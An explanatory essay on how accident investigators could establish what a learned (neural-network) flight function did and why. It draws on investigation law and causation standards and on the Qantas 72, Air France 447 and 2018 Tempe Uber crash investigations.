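# Explaining learned aircraft automation to accident investigators

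## What accident investigators need to know, and what pilots need to know

Aircraft makers and their suppliers have begun to test functions that engineers train on data, usually as neural networks, instead of writing as rules. Such a function might find a runway in a camera image or pick out a glider against a cloud. If an aircraft with one on board crashes, a safety investigation authority has to establish what the function did, why, and whether it contributed to the accident. These official bodies investigate to prevent future accidents, and they include the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA) in France and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). Pilots have to understand the same function in flight, for a different purpose. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats the two needs separately in its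 guidance, as "operational explainability" for users such as pilots and "development and post-operations explainability" for engineers, certifiers and investigators. Investigators' own use of AI, with tools like the safety-report analyser mentioned in AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, is a separate subject.

Imagine a twin-engine aircraft on final approach to a wet runway at dusk, with a landing aid that works from a camera in the nose. A neural network uses each picture to estimate how far the aircraft is left or right of the runway centreline, and the autopilot steers by that estimate. Sixty feet above the ground, the aircraft is on the centreline, but the estimate jumps to eight metres right and the autopilot banks left. At 120 knots on a normal three-degree approach, the aircraft would descend the remaining sixty feet in a little under six seconds.

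The pilot loses the first of those seconds noticing the problem. In the rest, the pilot needs to learn quickly only whether the aid is still within the conditions it was built for and whether to take over. A correct explanation of why the estimate jumped would be useless, because nobody could read it in time. A wrong cue does immediate harm. If the display wrongly reports good tracking, the pilot leaves the autopilot engaged. If it gives false warnings, the pilot abandons good approaches and eventually starts ignoring it. In a paper for a September conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) warned of both over-trust and under-trust.

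Suppose the pilot takes over too late, and the aircraft leaves the runway and loses its landing gear. The investigator who arrives the next day has months to work with the wreckage, a laboratory, and colleagues who specialise in engines, metallurgy and human performance, though perhaps none who has trained a neural network. The investigator needs to know why the estimate jumped on this approach, and whether the aircraft would have stayed on the runway if it had not. A mistake takes a long time to notice, and its effects last for years. If the investigator blames the low sun when the trigger was a dark strip of repaired asphalt, the operator will ban the aid at dusk but keep using it at noon on runways with the same repairs.

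The certifier, who decides whether the aid may enter service, needs an explanation before the investigator or the pilot does. Certifiers care about every approach the aid will make inside its operational design domain, the declared conditions in which it is meant to work. EASA's conference paper suggests that they ask how developers selected and labelled the training data and whether the tests covered abnormal and edge cases. An error at this stage puts the same fault into a whole fleet. The investigator needs more than the certifier's explanation, because proof that a network finds the centreline on 9,999 approaches in 10,000 is good evidence for approval but does not explain what went wrong on the other one.

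Researchers in explainable AI accept that an explanation depends on who receives it. In *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems*, Cantero, Galafate and colleagues (2024) distinguish expert users, who may want more detail, from developers, who want to understand a model's internal workings. Their examples range from air traffic prediction to spacecraft telemetry but don't include accident investigation.

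### How an official investigation works

Most countries investigate accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, which is set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under the current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the only objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and it must not apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened opens the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may each appoint a representative, whose advisers often include the manufacturer's own engineers. Investigators must have unrestricted access to all the evidence without delay, and any court case is separate from the investigation.

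In Annex 13, ICAO asks for causes or contributing factors only "if possible", so an authority that cannot explain a learned function's behaviour may still close its investigation and comply. From 26 November 2026, the annex will also cover remotely piloted aircraft that hold an airworthiness certificate or fly under an operator authorisation.

Within the European Union, and so for the BEA, these principles have the force of law through *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010). The investigator in charge may take control of the flight recorders immediately, call witnesses and require them to produce evidence, and consult the records of the manufacturer, the operator, the type certificate holder and EASA, regardless of any duty of confidentiality. For a learned function, access to records probably matters most, because the training pictures and test results are on a supplier's servers. The regulation's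 list of record holders does not name equipment suppliers, but anyone involved in designing or making the aircraft must preserve documents and recordings related to the accident, and the power over witnesses should extend to a supplier's staff.

The regulation also requires an investigation authority to be independent of the bodies that certify aircraft. EASA's representatives may attend component examinations, tests and simulations, except when these relate to determining the causes. The final report should come out within twelve months if possible. It usually takes longer, especially after major accidents, according to EASA's public guide, *Understanding aircraft accident investigations*.

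### Causes, contributing factors and "probable cause"

ICAO defines causes as "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination thereof, which led to the accident". Contributing factors are actions, omissions, events or conditions whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe. Identifying a cause or contributing factor does not imply that anyone was at fault.

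ICAO added the definition of contributing factors only in 2013, after years of argument over whether to keep the word "causes". At a 2008 meeting, some participants suspected that the proposed changes were an indirect response to criminal prosecutions after accidents (ICAO, 2008). One view was that an authority that stopped explaining why accidents happen might lose influence to organisations with less expertise or impartiality. The international federation of airline pilots, IFALPA, still wants the word removed. In *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), it argued that journalists often read only the paragraph of a long report headed "causes" or "probable causes", and that the public then sees a complicated event as a few avoidable errors. The federation lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose authorities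 never used the word or have dropped it.

US federal law requires the NTSB to establish the cause or probable cause of an accident. Its major reports end with a short statement of probable cause, often with contributing factors, on which the Board's members vote. France's BEA has more latitude because the European regulation refers to "cause(s) and/or contributing factors". Its 2012 report on Air France 447 listed a succession of events under the heading of causes, followed by a combination of factors that could explain them.

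The ATSB has the most explicit system for identifying contributing factors. Its *Investigation report terminology* counts something as a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or been as serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have arisen. Each candidate must pass tests for existence (was it there?) and influence (did it matter?). "Probable" means 66 per cent or more. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) contrasted this with the standard of more than 50 per cent in Australian inquests and civil courts, at least for factors close to the accident.

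The gap between ICAO's wording and the ATSB's is wider than it looks. Say that a wrong estimate from the landing aid doubles the risk of leaving the runway. Its absence would have reduced the probability, so it meets ICAO's definition. But if half of the excursions that follow wrong estimates would have happened anyway, the chance that this one would not have happened is only one half, and the ATSB's threshold is two thirds. The risk would have to triple to get there. (The arithmetic assumes that a wrong estimate never prevents an excursion and does not merely coincide with some other hazard, such as a crosswind.)

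If the evidence falls short of the threshold, the ATSB can still report the wrong estimate as an "other factor that increased risk". That category covers factors that probably did not contribute and factors for which there was too little evidence to decide. Findings about learned functions may often fall into it. Investigators could show that a network is unreliable on wet runways, and have good reason to recommend changes, without being able to show that this unreliability caused a particular aircraft to run off the runway.

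The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* describes how the bureau reasons "link by link" through a chain of events. Its investigators judge a factor by its effect on the next factor in the chain, whereas inquiries into responsibility generally judge it by its effect on the accident itself. In the imagined landing, the asphalt strip produces the wrong estimate, and the wrong estimate takes the aircraft off the runway. If investigators are 66 per cent sure of each link, and the two judgements are independent, they can be only about 44 per cent sure of the whole chain. The ATSB, which chose this method because its concern is future safety, would still count the strip as a contributing factor, but a court deciding whether the strip caused the crash might well disagree.

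Both links are counterfactual claims, or claims about what would have happened otherwise. Such claims are ordinary in accident analysis. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter on failures in high-technology systems, uses counterfactual reasoning to separate causal factors from the context of an incident. A learned function adds a link from the picture to the number, which older accidents did not have.

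### Evidence and flight recorders

Investigators can use any evidence that bears on the event: recorder data, wreckage, maintenance files, air traffic control recordings, witness statements, medical examinations, component tests and simulations. ATSB investigators check where sources agree and conflict, expect some evidence to be vague or contradictory, and test competing hypotheses by weighing the relevance and credibility of the evidence for and against each. They rarely use mathematical probability, and they nearly always choose between "likely" and "very likely" by judgement. According to the ATSB's *About investigation reports*, the final report must present the evidence, followed by a safety analysis that justifies the findings.

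An investigator could in principle use the output of an explanation technique for neural networks, such as an attribution method, which scores how much each part of a picture mattered to one output. The investigator would have to defend these scores as they would defend a metallurgist's reading of a fracture, and say what other evidence supports them.

Recorders are usually the best evidence. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as airspeed, altitude, heading and control positions, sampled throughout the flight. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech and other cockpit sounds, including alarms. Image recorders, which film the cockpit or its displays, are much less common. For the imagined landing, the data and voice recorders would capture the aircraft's path, the bank to the left and whatever the pilot said, but not the image that went into the network. A device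 that stored that image could still count as a flight recorder under ICAO's definition, which covers "any type of recorder" installed to complement accident investigation.

European law protects cockpit recordings more strictly than flight data. Under the European Union regulation, nobody may use cockpit voice and image recordings for anything except the safety investigation, unless the competent judicial or national authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm. Flight data may also be used for maintenance and airworthiness purposes. The legislators evidently had the crew's privacy in mind, so it is unclear whether the rule on cockpit recordings covers pictures from a camera pointed at the runway.

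### From a picture to a steering command

To a computer a picture is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. A modest grey image of 640 by 480 points makes 307,200 of them. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, the weights, adds the products together with one more fixed number, and passes the sum on if it is positive or a zero if it is not:

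output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A unit might have two inputs, the brightness of two neighbouring points in the picture, with weights of 1 and −1 and b equal to zero. If the first point is white paint with a brightness of 200 and the second is asphalt at 50, the unit gives 150. If the points are equally bright, it gives zero. Its two weights show that it responds to an edge.

The network becomes hard to explain when thousands of these units feed the next layer, and so on through the layers to a last unit that produces a single number, such as eight metres right. The edge of a painted line gives a high value in the first layer, but so do a wet streak and the border of a repair. Whether the final estimate follows the paint or the repair depends on all the later sums together. No single weight represents the centreline, and no engineer chose any weight for a reason that could go in a design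 document. The engineers start with random weights, run a picture through the network, compare the output with the true position, and let a program shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over a very large number of pictures and keep the final weights.

In conventional software, an investigator can find the line that issued a command, read its threshold and look up the requirement behind it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that software certification is founded on this ability to trace behaviour back to documented requirements. With a neural network, the investigator can read every weight and learn almost nothing. In AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, Bas Gouverneur, chief executive of Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops learned systems for aircraft, describes millions of parameters,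 "too many parameters for a human to control and trace".

A function learned from data can still be readable. Cantero and colleagues count linear regressions and decision trees as transparent models because a person can follow how they reach a result. Learned functions become unreadable when they are large and have many layers, like the networks that process camera images.

Daedalean's networks help the investigator in one way, because the company trains them in the laboratory and then freezes them. Gouverneur told the journalist Scerri that the company checks the algorithm on a separate dataset, locks it and only then loads it into the avionics, with later versions arriving as periodic updates. The same input therefore always gives the same output, so an investigator who has the exact picture and the exact version of the network should be able to run it again and get the same wrong estimate.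 AOPA, the American pilots' association, went further and called such a system "always predictable", but being able to reproduce an output afterwards doesn't mean that anybody could have predicted it. That would require knowing in advance what the network does with a wet runway, low sun and a dark repair all in one picture.

### Learned functions in aircraft in late 2026

No safety-critical learned function appears to have civil certification yet. AOPA reported in late 2025 that none did, and no authority or company seems to have announced one since. The closest candidate is PilotEye, a camera-based system that detects aircraft and other hazards and alerts the pilot. Daedalean is developing it with the American avionics maker Avidyne, and a helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. According to AIN (2025), Daedalean was seeking approval from EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration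 at design assurance level C, the middle of five levels that set how rigorous development must be according to the harm a failure could cause. It expected approval by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that an EASA manager later spoke of early 2026. Daedalean's own earlier roadmap gave 2023, so any new date deserves caution.

Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named runway-overrun alerting, which warns a crew that the aircraft may not stop in the remaining runway, as another likely candidate for the first AI certification. Embraer has since won European certification for such a system on its E-Jet E2 family, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026). But engineers can also write these alerts as ordinary rules, so the approval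 alone is not evidence that Embraer's system is learned.

Experimental systems go further. Daedalean built a visual landing guidance system around a neural network, similar to the imagined landing aid, and studied it in a joint project with EASA, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. The roadmap was for it to move from assistance to direct control of the aircraft, for emergency landings, by 2024. Avidyne plans eventually to couple PilotEye to an autopilot so that it can help avoid collisions, according to Aerospace Testing International. *AI in commercial aviation*, on the trade site Fliegerfaust, describes large manufacturers' tests of computer vision for diversion, landing and taxiing with the crew still in charge. The US Air Force has let AI fly a modified F-16 called VISTA in a mock dogfight against a human-flown F-16, with its Secretary,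 Frank Kendall, on board VISTA. Abend, a retired airline captain, judged the result a draw.

Airlines use machine learning mostly on the ground, for flight planning, predictive maintenance and inspecting aircraft for damage, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*. The European rules for uses closer to the controls are still drafts. EASA proposed its first general requirements in November 2025 and took public comments until March 2026. It had not yet answered them by its September conference, AVweb reported. A second proposal is meant to apply those requirements to individual fields of aviation.

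## Qantas 72 and Air France 447: explaining automation whose logic can be read

Two accidents to the Airbus A330, a twin-engine airliner with computer-controlled flight surfaces, show how far readable software helps an investigator. In October 2008, the flight control computers of Qantas flight 72 twice pushed the nose down in cruise without a command from the pilots. In June 2009, Air France flight 447 stalled and fell into the Atlantic after ice crystals had probably blocked its airspeed probes. Engineers had written both aircraft's control logic as rules, but each investigation still took about three years and left questions open.

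### The dives on Qantas 72

Flight 72 left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), it was cruising at 37,000 feet in fine weather at about 12:40 local time when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false values to other systems. These units supply airspeed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

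The false values came in short spikes between correct readings. The true angle of attack was about 2 degrees, but the faulty unit repeatedly sent 50.6. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew heard repeated brief stall and overspeed warnings. The captain, now flying by hand, stopped trusting his own display and used the standby instruments and the first officer's display. None of the messages he saw indicated a problem with the flight controls.

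Three primary computers control the A330's elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. If the angle of attack is too high, they lower the nose whatever the pilot does with the stick. A false reading could therefore cause a dive, so Airbus gave the computers rules for handling one. In simplified form:

1. The computer compares the three units' readings 25 times a second. If one differs from the middle value by more than a set amount for more than one second, the computer rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
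2. To calculate its commands, the computer uses the average of units 1 and 2, and limits how fast that average may change.
3. If unit 1 or unit 2 suddenly departs from the middle value, the computer ignores both and uses the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, the computer takes the current average once, with no limit on its change and no comparison between units, and then returns to normal.

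The computers used the middle of the three values for most other measurements, but not for angle of attack, although it would have been simpler. The angle-of-attack sensors for units 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both can be wrong in the same way, which would make the middle value wrong even though the left sensor is correct.

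Under these rules a single short spike did no harm, because it was over before the computer stopped using the stored value. A reading that went wrong and stayed wrong did no harm either, because the computer rejected the unit after one second. The rules failed only if one spike ended within a second, so that the computer kept the unit, and another spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first had begun. The computer then accepted the false reading at the one moment when it made no check. For the first dive, the investigation arrived at this sequence:

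| Time from the start of the first spike | Unit 1 sends | Unit 2 sends | Value the computer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | a spike of less than a second | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° (average) |
| After about 1.6 seconds | correct value again | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

The limit on rapid change, which normally kept a false value from having much effect, now slowed the return to the correct one. For about 1.8 seconds the computer calculated that the aircraft was near a stall, and the captain's stick had no influence on pitch. Two protective functions together commanded 10 degrees of elevator, 4 from the one that guards against stalling and 6 from the one that counters a tendency of the nose to rise at high speed.

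At 12:42:27 the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain returned it to its assigned altitude. A gentler dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 people seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

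### Working back from the elevators

The investigators could not simply feed the recorded readings back into the software, because most of the readings were missing. The faulty unit sent the angle of attack 16 times a second, but the flight data recorder stored it only once a second. The recorder did not store the computers' pitch commands, but it did store the elevators' positions, twice a second, and the pilots' stick movements.

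Airbus worked backwards from these for the investigation, using an engineering simulator that dated from the aircraft's development. Its engineers first put in the recorded elevator movements, which were enough to explain the dive and so ruled out turbulence. They then put in the captain's stick movements, which could not account for the elevator movements. Finally, they put in two spikes 1.2 seconds apart and varied how long the second one lasted beyond the end of the stored-value period. At about 0.4 seconds, the simulated elevator movements matched the recorded ones. The spike must therefore have lasted at least 0.4 seconds. It must also have lasted less than one second, because otherwise the computer would have rejected the unit.

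The fault messages provided a separate check. Each flight control computer has two channels that make the same calculation from readings taken at slightly different times. When a spike got through, the channels briefly disagreed, and the computers shut down some of their own functions and transferred control to one another. The ATSB went through the recorded messages in order and found them consistent with the software's logic.

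The second dive was harder to match, because one pair of spikes did not reproduce it. The scenario that did needed at least four spikes and two stored-value periods, and one of the spikes had a value of 16.9 degrees, which the recorder did not log until more than 25 minutes later. Many spikes never reached the recorder, so this does not rule out the scenario, but the second reconstruction shows a possible sequence of events more than an established one. The bureau's summary of the simulations was suitably cautious. It wrote that spikes 1.2 seconds apart "could lead" to pitch-down commands, and that the commands were consistent with the elevator movements.

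The ATSB also wanted to know why reviews had not caught the flaw in the rule, and said in an interim report that it was examining the software's design, hazard analysis, testing and certification. Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, none of which exposed the flaw. Its engineers had considered two units failing in the same way at the same time and judged that extremely improbable, but they had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, which protects against programming mistakes, but both teams worked from the same specification, so a gap in it would have affected both channels.

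Qantas 72 was the only known case in which this limitation had affected an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. One case in that many hours was within the rate that certification rules allowed for an effect this severe. Airbus then redesigned the rule so that false data from any one unit would not affect it, as the ATSB (2011) recorded when it closed the safety issue.

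### The trigger that nobody found

The ATSB could not determine exactly how or why the data unit failed. It concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, so that the unit sent out some other quantity labelled as an angle of attack. The ATSB found that the failure was "probably initiated by a single, rare type of trigger event", combined with a slight weakness in the processor hardware.

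Investigators considered software bugs, corrupted software, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and found each unlikely. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* describes long-running speculation about a naval radio station near Learmonth, which grew after another Qantas A330 had a similar fault in the same area that December. The ATSB judged the station an unlikely cause too. The remaining explanation was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, but there was "insufficient evidence available" to confirm it or rule it out. Investigators knew of only three such failures in 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit.

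The ATSB did not need to identify what triggered the data unit's failure to find the accident's cause. It stated without qualification that the accident came from the combination of a software limitation and a failure mode in the data unit, and used "probably" only for events inside the unit. Because Airbus knew exactly which rule had failed, it could remove the fault. Northrop Grumman, which made the data unit, did not know the mechanism of the failure, so there was little it could redesign. It improved the unit's self-test to make it more likely to detect such a failure.

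### The unrecorded commands on Air France 447

Investigators could also read the logic of Air France 447's computers, but they needed to know what the computers had shown the pilots. The aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. According to the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), its measured airspeeds became inconsistent at 2:10:05 universal time and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

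Each pilot's main display includes a flight director, a pair of bars that show how to move the aircraft to follow a selected path. When the horizontal bar is above the aircraft symbol, following it means raising the nose. The bars disappear when the guidance computers reject too many of the airspeed readings, and they can return when two readings agree again, even if both are wrong. The procedure for unreliable airspeed therefore requires the flight directors to be off. On this flight the crew left them on, and the bars repeatedly disappeared and returned.

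The flight data recorder had not stored the positions of the flight director bars, so investigators "had to 'rebuild' data", according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). Search teams did not find the recorder on the seabed until May 2011, and the readout began on 13 May, according to the BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 registered F-GZCP and operated by Air France*.

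The BEA could recalculate the bars because it had the rules that positioned them, but the recorder had not stored one of the inputs, the airspeed from the right-hand side of the aircraft. Investigators partly reconstructed it from other recorded data, the memory of two guidance computers recovered from the wreck, and maintenance messages that the aircraft had transmitted in flight. This gave them the earliest and latest times at which the right-hand probe could have frozen and cleared, but not what happened in between.

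The investigators therefore worked with two versions, one assuming the longest possible probe blockage and the other the shortest. They ran the flight director's logic on both, which gave the highest and lowest possible positions of the horizontal bar at each moment. For much of the period these were close together. For the ten seconds from 2:10:26, when the flight director's mode called for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, they could establish only the highest position. From 2:10:47 the mode called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute for almost a minute. The stall warning began to sound continuously four seconds into that period.

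The BEA could be more certain about the flight controls. It recalculated the movements of the elevators and horizontal stabiliser from the pilots' inputs, and the results were consistent with the recording to the end of the flight. It also simulated the aircraft's motion, but only up to 2:10:54, because after that the aircraft was outside the conditions that test flights had covered. In a simulation with no pilot inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. This counterfactual test is strong evidence that the pilot's inputs caused the climb.

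Investigators could not test the bars' influence on the pilot in this way. The BEA's list of factors that could explain the accident included flight director indications that may have led the crew to believe that their actions were appropriate. AIN went further in its headline, writing that the pilot "slavishly followed" the commands. A complete recording of the bars would have shown how closely the stick tracked them, but not whether the pilot was looking at them.

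Investigators still made mistakes about software whose logic could be read. In its interim reports, the BEA explained one maintenance message by assuming that the crew had selected a certain display mode. It later learned that the software did not check the mode before sending the message, and the flight recorder confirmed that the crew had never selected that mode.

### What became of the BEA's recommendations

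The BEA asked regulators to require aircraft to record the positions of the flight director bars, and the flight information displayed on the right-hand side as well as the left. It also called for image recorders that would film the whole instrument panel, with strict rules to keep the pictures confidential. According to Aviation Safety magazine, the BEA wanted the aircraft to announce when a flight director disengaged or re-engaged. It also wanted a review of the stall warning, which went silent when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, as it did during much of the final descent.

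Regulators can decline such requests. EASA commits to sending a first reply within 90 days, according to its *Annual Safety Recommendations Review* (2025), and the investigation authority can then rate the answer. Authorities had rated 25 of EASA's final replies from 2024 adequate or partly adequate and ten not adequate, and had yet to assess many others.

Rules on recorded data have moved slowly in the direction the BEA wanted. In its *Explanatory Note to Decision 2016/012/R* (2016), EASA adopted a newer industry specification for flight data recorders on future aircraft, partly to answer five safety recommendations and partly to match ICAO's standards. ICAO's list of parameters for aircraft types whose makers applied for certification from 2023 onwards includes the flight director's commands. For large aeroplanes in that group, ICAO also requires recorders to store what the electronic displays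 show and which switches the crew moves, which would capture much of what a camera would without filming anyone. Aircraft already in service are outside these requirements, and no major regulator appears to have made cockpit cameras compulsory on them, so an A330 of the same age could still crash without a record of what its flight directors were showing.

### What a network's weights would not have given them

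Because the Qantas rule was written down, investigators could work out what it would do on flights that had never taken place. They could show that the same fault was very unlikely to cause a worse accident near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only after two seconds of high readings, but the computer rejects the unit sending them after one. The other protective function does not work at low speed or with the landing gear down. Investigators could not make such an argument about the landing aid imagined in the previous section. They could run its network on thousands of pictures of wet runways and learn how it behaved on those, but they could only estimate how it would behave on others.

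A readable rule also helped the investigators recover missing evidence. Because the Qantas calculation used only a few numbers, they could work out from the movement of the elevators that an unrecorded spike had lasted between 0.4 seconds and one second. The landing aid reduces a whole picture to one number, and so many different pictures would produce the same wrong estimate that nobody could reconstruct a lost picture from it.

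Some of the Qantas evidence would have been just as good if the flight control computers had contained a neural network. If the network's weights had been fixed and the recorder had kept every reading, investigators could have replayed the readings and seen the dive command appear. They could then have deleted the second spike and seen the command disappear. That would have established that the spikes caused the dive, and would probably have supported a causal finding. It would not have shown that the danger lay in the 1.2-second interval between the spikes. Investigators might have found this by trying many combinations of spikes, but only if somebody had thought to vary the timing.

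A learned system would also have been harder to repair. Airbus could change one rule and reason from the new version that false data from a single unit would do no harm. Retraining a network changes many weights at once, so engineers have to test whether the old fault has gone and whether new ones have appeared. If they could not identify the cause of the failure, they would be in much the same position as Northrop Grumman, able to add a monitor that detects the fault but unable to show that they had removed it.

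## The 2018 Tempe crash: the NTSB examines a learned perception system

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, which investigates road crashes as well as air accidents, had to find out what the car's software had output about the scene ahead and whether that contributed to her death. A failed landing aid would raise the same questions. The investigators published the software's outputs with times given to the tenth of a second.

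According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car drove itself along a mapped route that Uber's fleet had covered about 50,000 times. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

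The car's perception software turned the sensor readings into a list of objects. It sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. Engineers usually train software to do this kind of sorting, and the Board described the development of such cars as relying on "still-evolving technology and machine learning". The software then predicted where each object would go. The NTSB could set out this second step as rules, which in simplified form were:

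1. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane gets the goal of travelling along that lane.
2. An "other" object gets no goal. The software treats it as stationary and ignores it unless it is directly in the car's path.
3. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk gets no explicit goal either, but the software may predict a crossing from the person's speed if it keeps classifying them as a pedestrian.
4. The software combines the goal with the object's earlier positions, its tracking history. If the object's class changes, the software discards the history and starts again.

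### The last six seconds

Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right-hand lane, where the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The NTSB gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none | continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary | continued |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | continued |
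| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between next lane and stationary | continued |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | continued |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | continued |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around the object; already slowing slightly for a planned turn |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | could no longer steer around; held back braking for one second |
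| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded those positions and predicted a stationary object. When the classification briefly stayed the same, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle was travelling up the next lane. Neither prediction put anything in front of the car, so neither triggered braking.

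Uber's emergency rules took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then withheld braking for one second, without alerting the operator, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. After that second, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

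The one-second delay mattered less than the earlier predictions, because by 1.2 seconds before impact the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its own limits. If it had started braking then and increased its braking as quickly as Uber's limit allowed, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit that Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times as high, and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Both estimates are rough arithmetic from the published speeds.

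### Where the timeline came from

The investigators depended on Uber for the software's record. The company gave them a summary of the relevant events and, at their request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, which they used to build the timeline. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that worked on this part of the investigation consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo.

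The investigators could check Uber's data on the car's speed and movements against records from the Volvo's own control modules, and the two matched. Volvo's driver-assistance systems might have provided a second record of what was in the road, but they had recorded nothing because they switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. The investigators therefore had only Uber's data for the classifications.

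Even with a full log, investigators needed time to establish what the software had done. The Board's preliminary report, which Fortune (2018) described two months after the crash, said the system had identified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and had recognised that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report begins with "vehicle" and gives 1.2 seconds. The Vehicle Automation Report contains both versions, with "vehicle" first in its table and "other" first in its text. These small differences probably arose because the radar and the lidar each classified her, so someone had to decide which label counted as the system's first.

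The video recordings were a poor guide both to what the operator could have seen and to what information the software had. Herzberg became visible in them only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the lidar had detected her. But when police drove the same car slowly towards the site four nights later, the officer at the wheel could see a stand-in wearing dark clothes from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that the road had been considerably brighter than it looked in the video.

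### What the data did not explain

The log shows when the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but not why. The NTSB's technical report identifies the software version, but not the classifier's design, its training examples, or how close it came to choosing "pedestrian". The training examples may have included few people pushing bicycles, the lidar may have returned too few points from her at that distance, or the outline of a person and a bicycle together may have resembled something else. Choosing between these explanations would have required the classifier itself and time to experiment with it.

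The Board wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This explains why the system predicted her path wrongly, but not why it misclassified her. By the NTSB's own account, the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but gave them no goal of crossing. The missing crosswalk could have affected her classification only if the classifier used an object's position on the map as an input, and the Board did not claim that it did. Elsewhere, the Board attributed the failure to the difficulty of the task, writing that "object identification is a challenging task for any ADS", or automated driving system, but a difficulty shared by every such system cannot explain this particular error.

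The ATSB had likewise been unable to say what triggered the data unit's failure on Qantas 72. In Tempe, the rule that discarded the tracking history played much the same part as Airbus's 1.2-second rule, except that it turned a series of brief errors into no command at all instead of a dangerous one. Anyone who read the rule could see how it had this effect.

### Testing what would have prevented the crash

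In one of several counterfactual tests the Board collected, Uber ran the crash on a version of its software from September 2018. Uber reported that this version would have classified Herzberg correctly about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would also have predicted that she would cross in front of the car, and started braking in time to prevent the collision.

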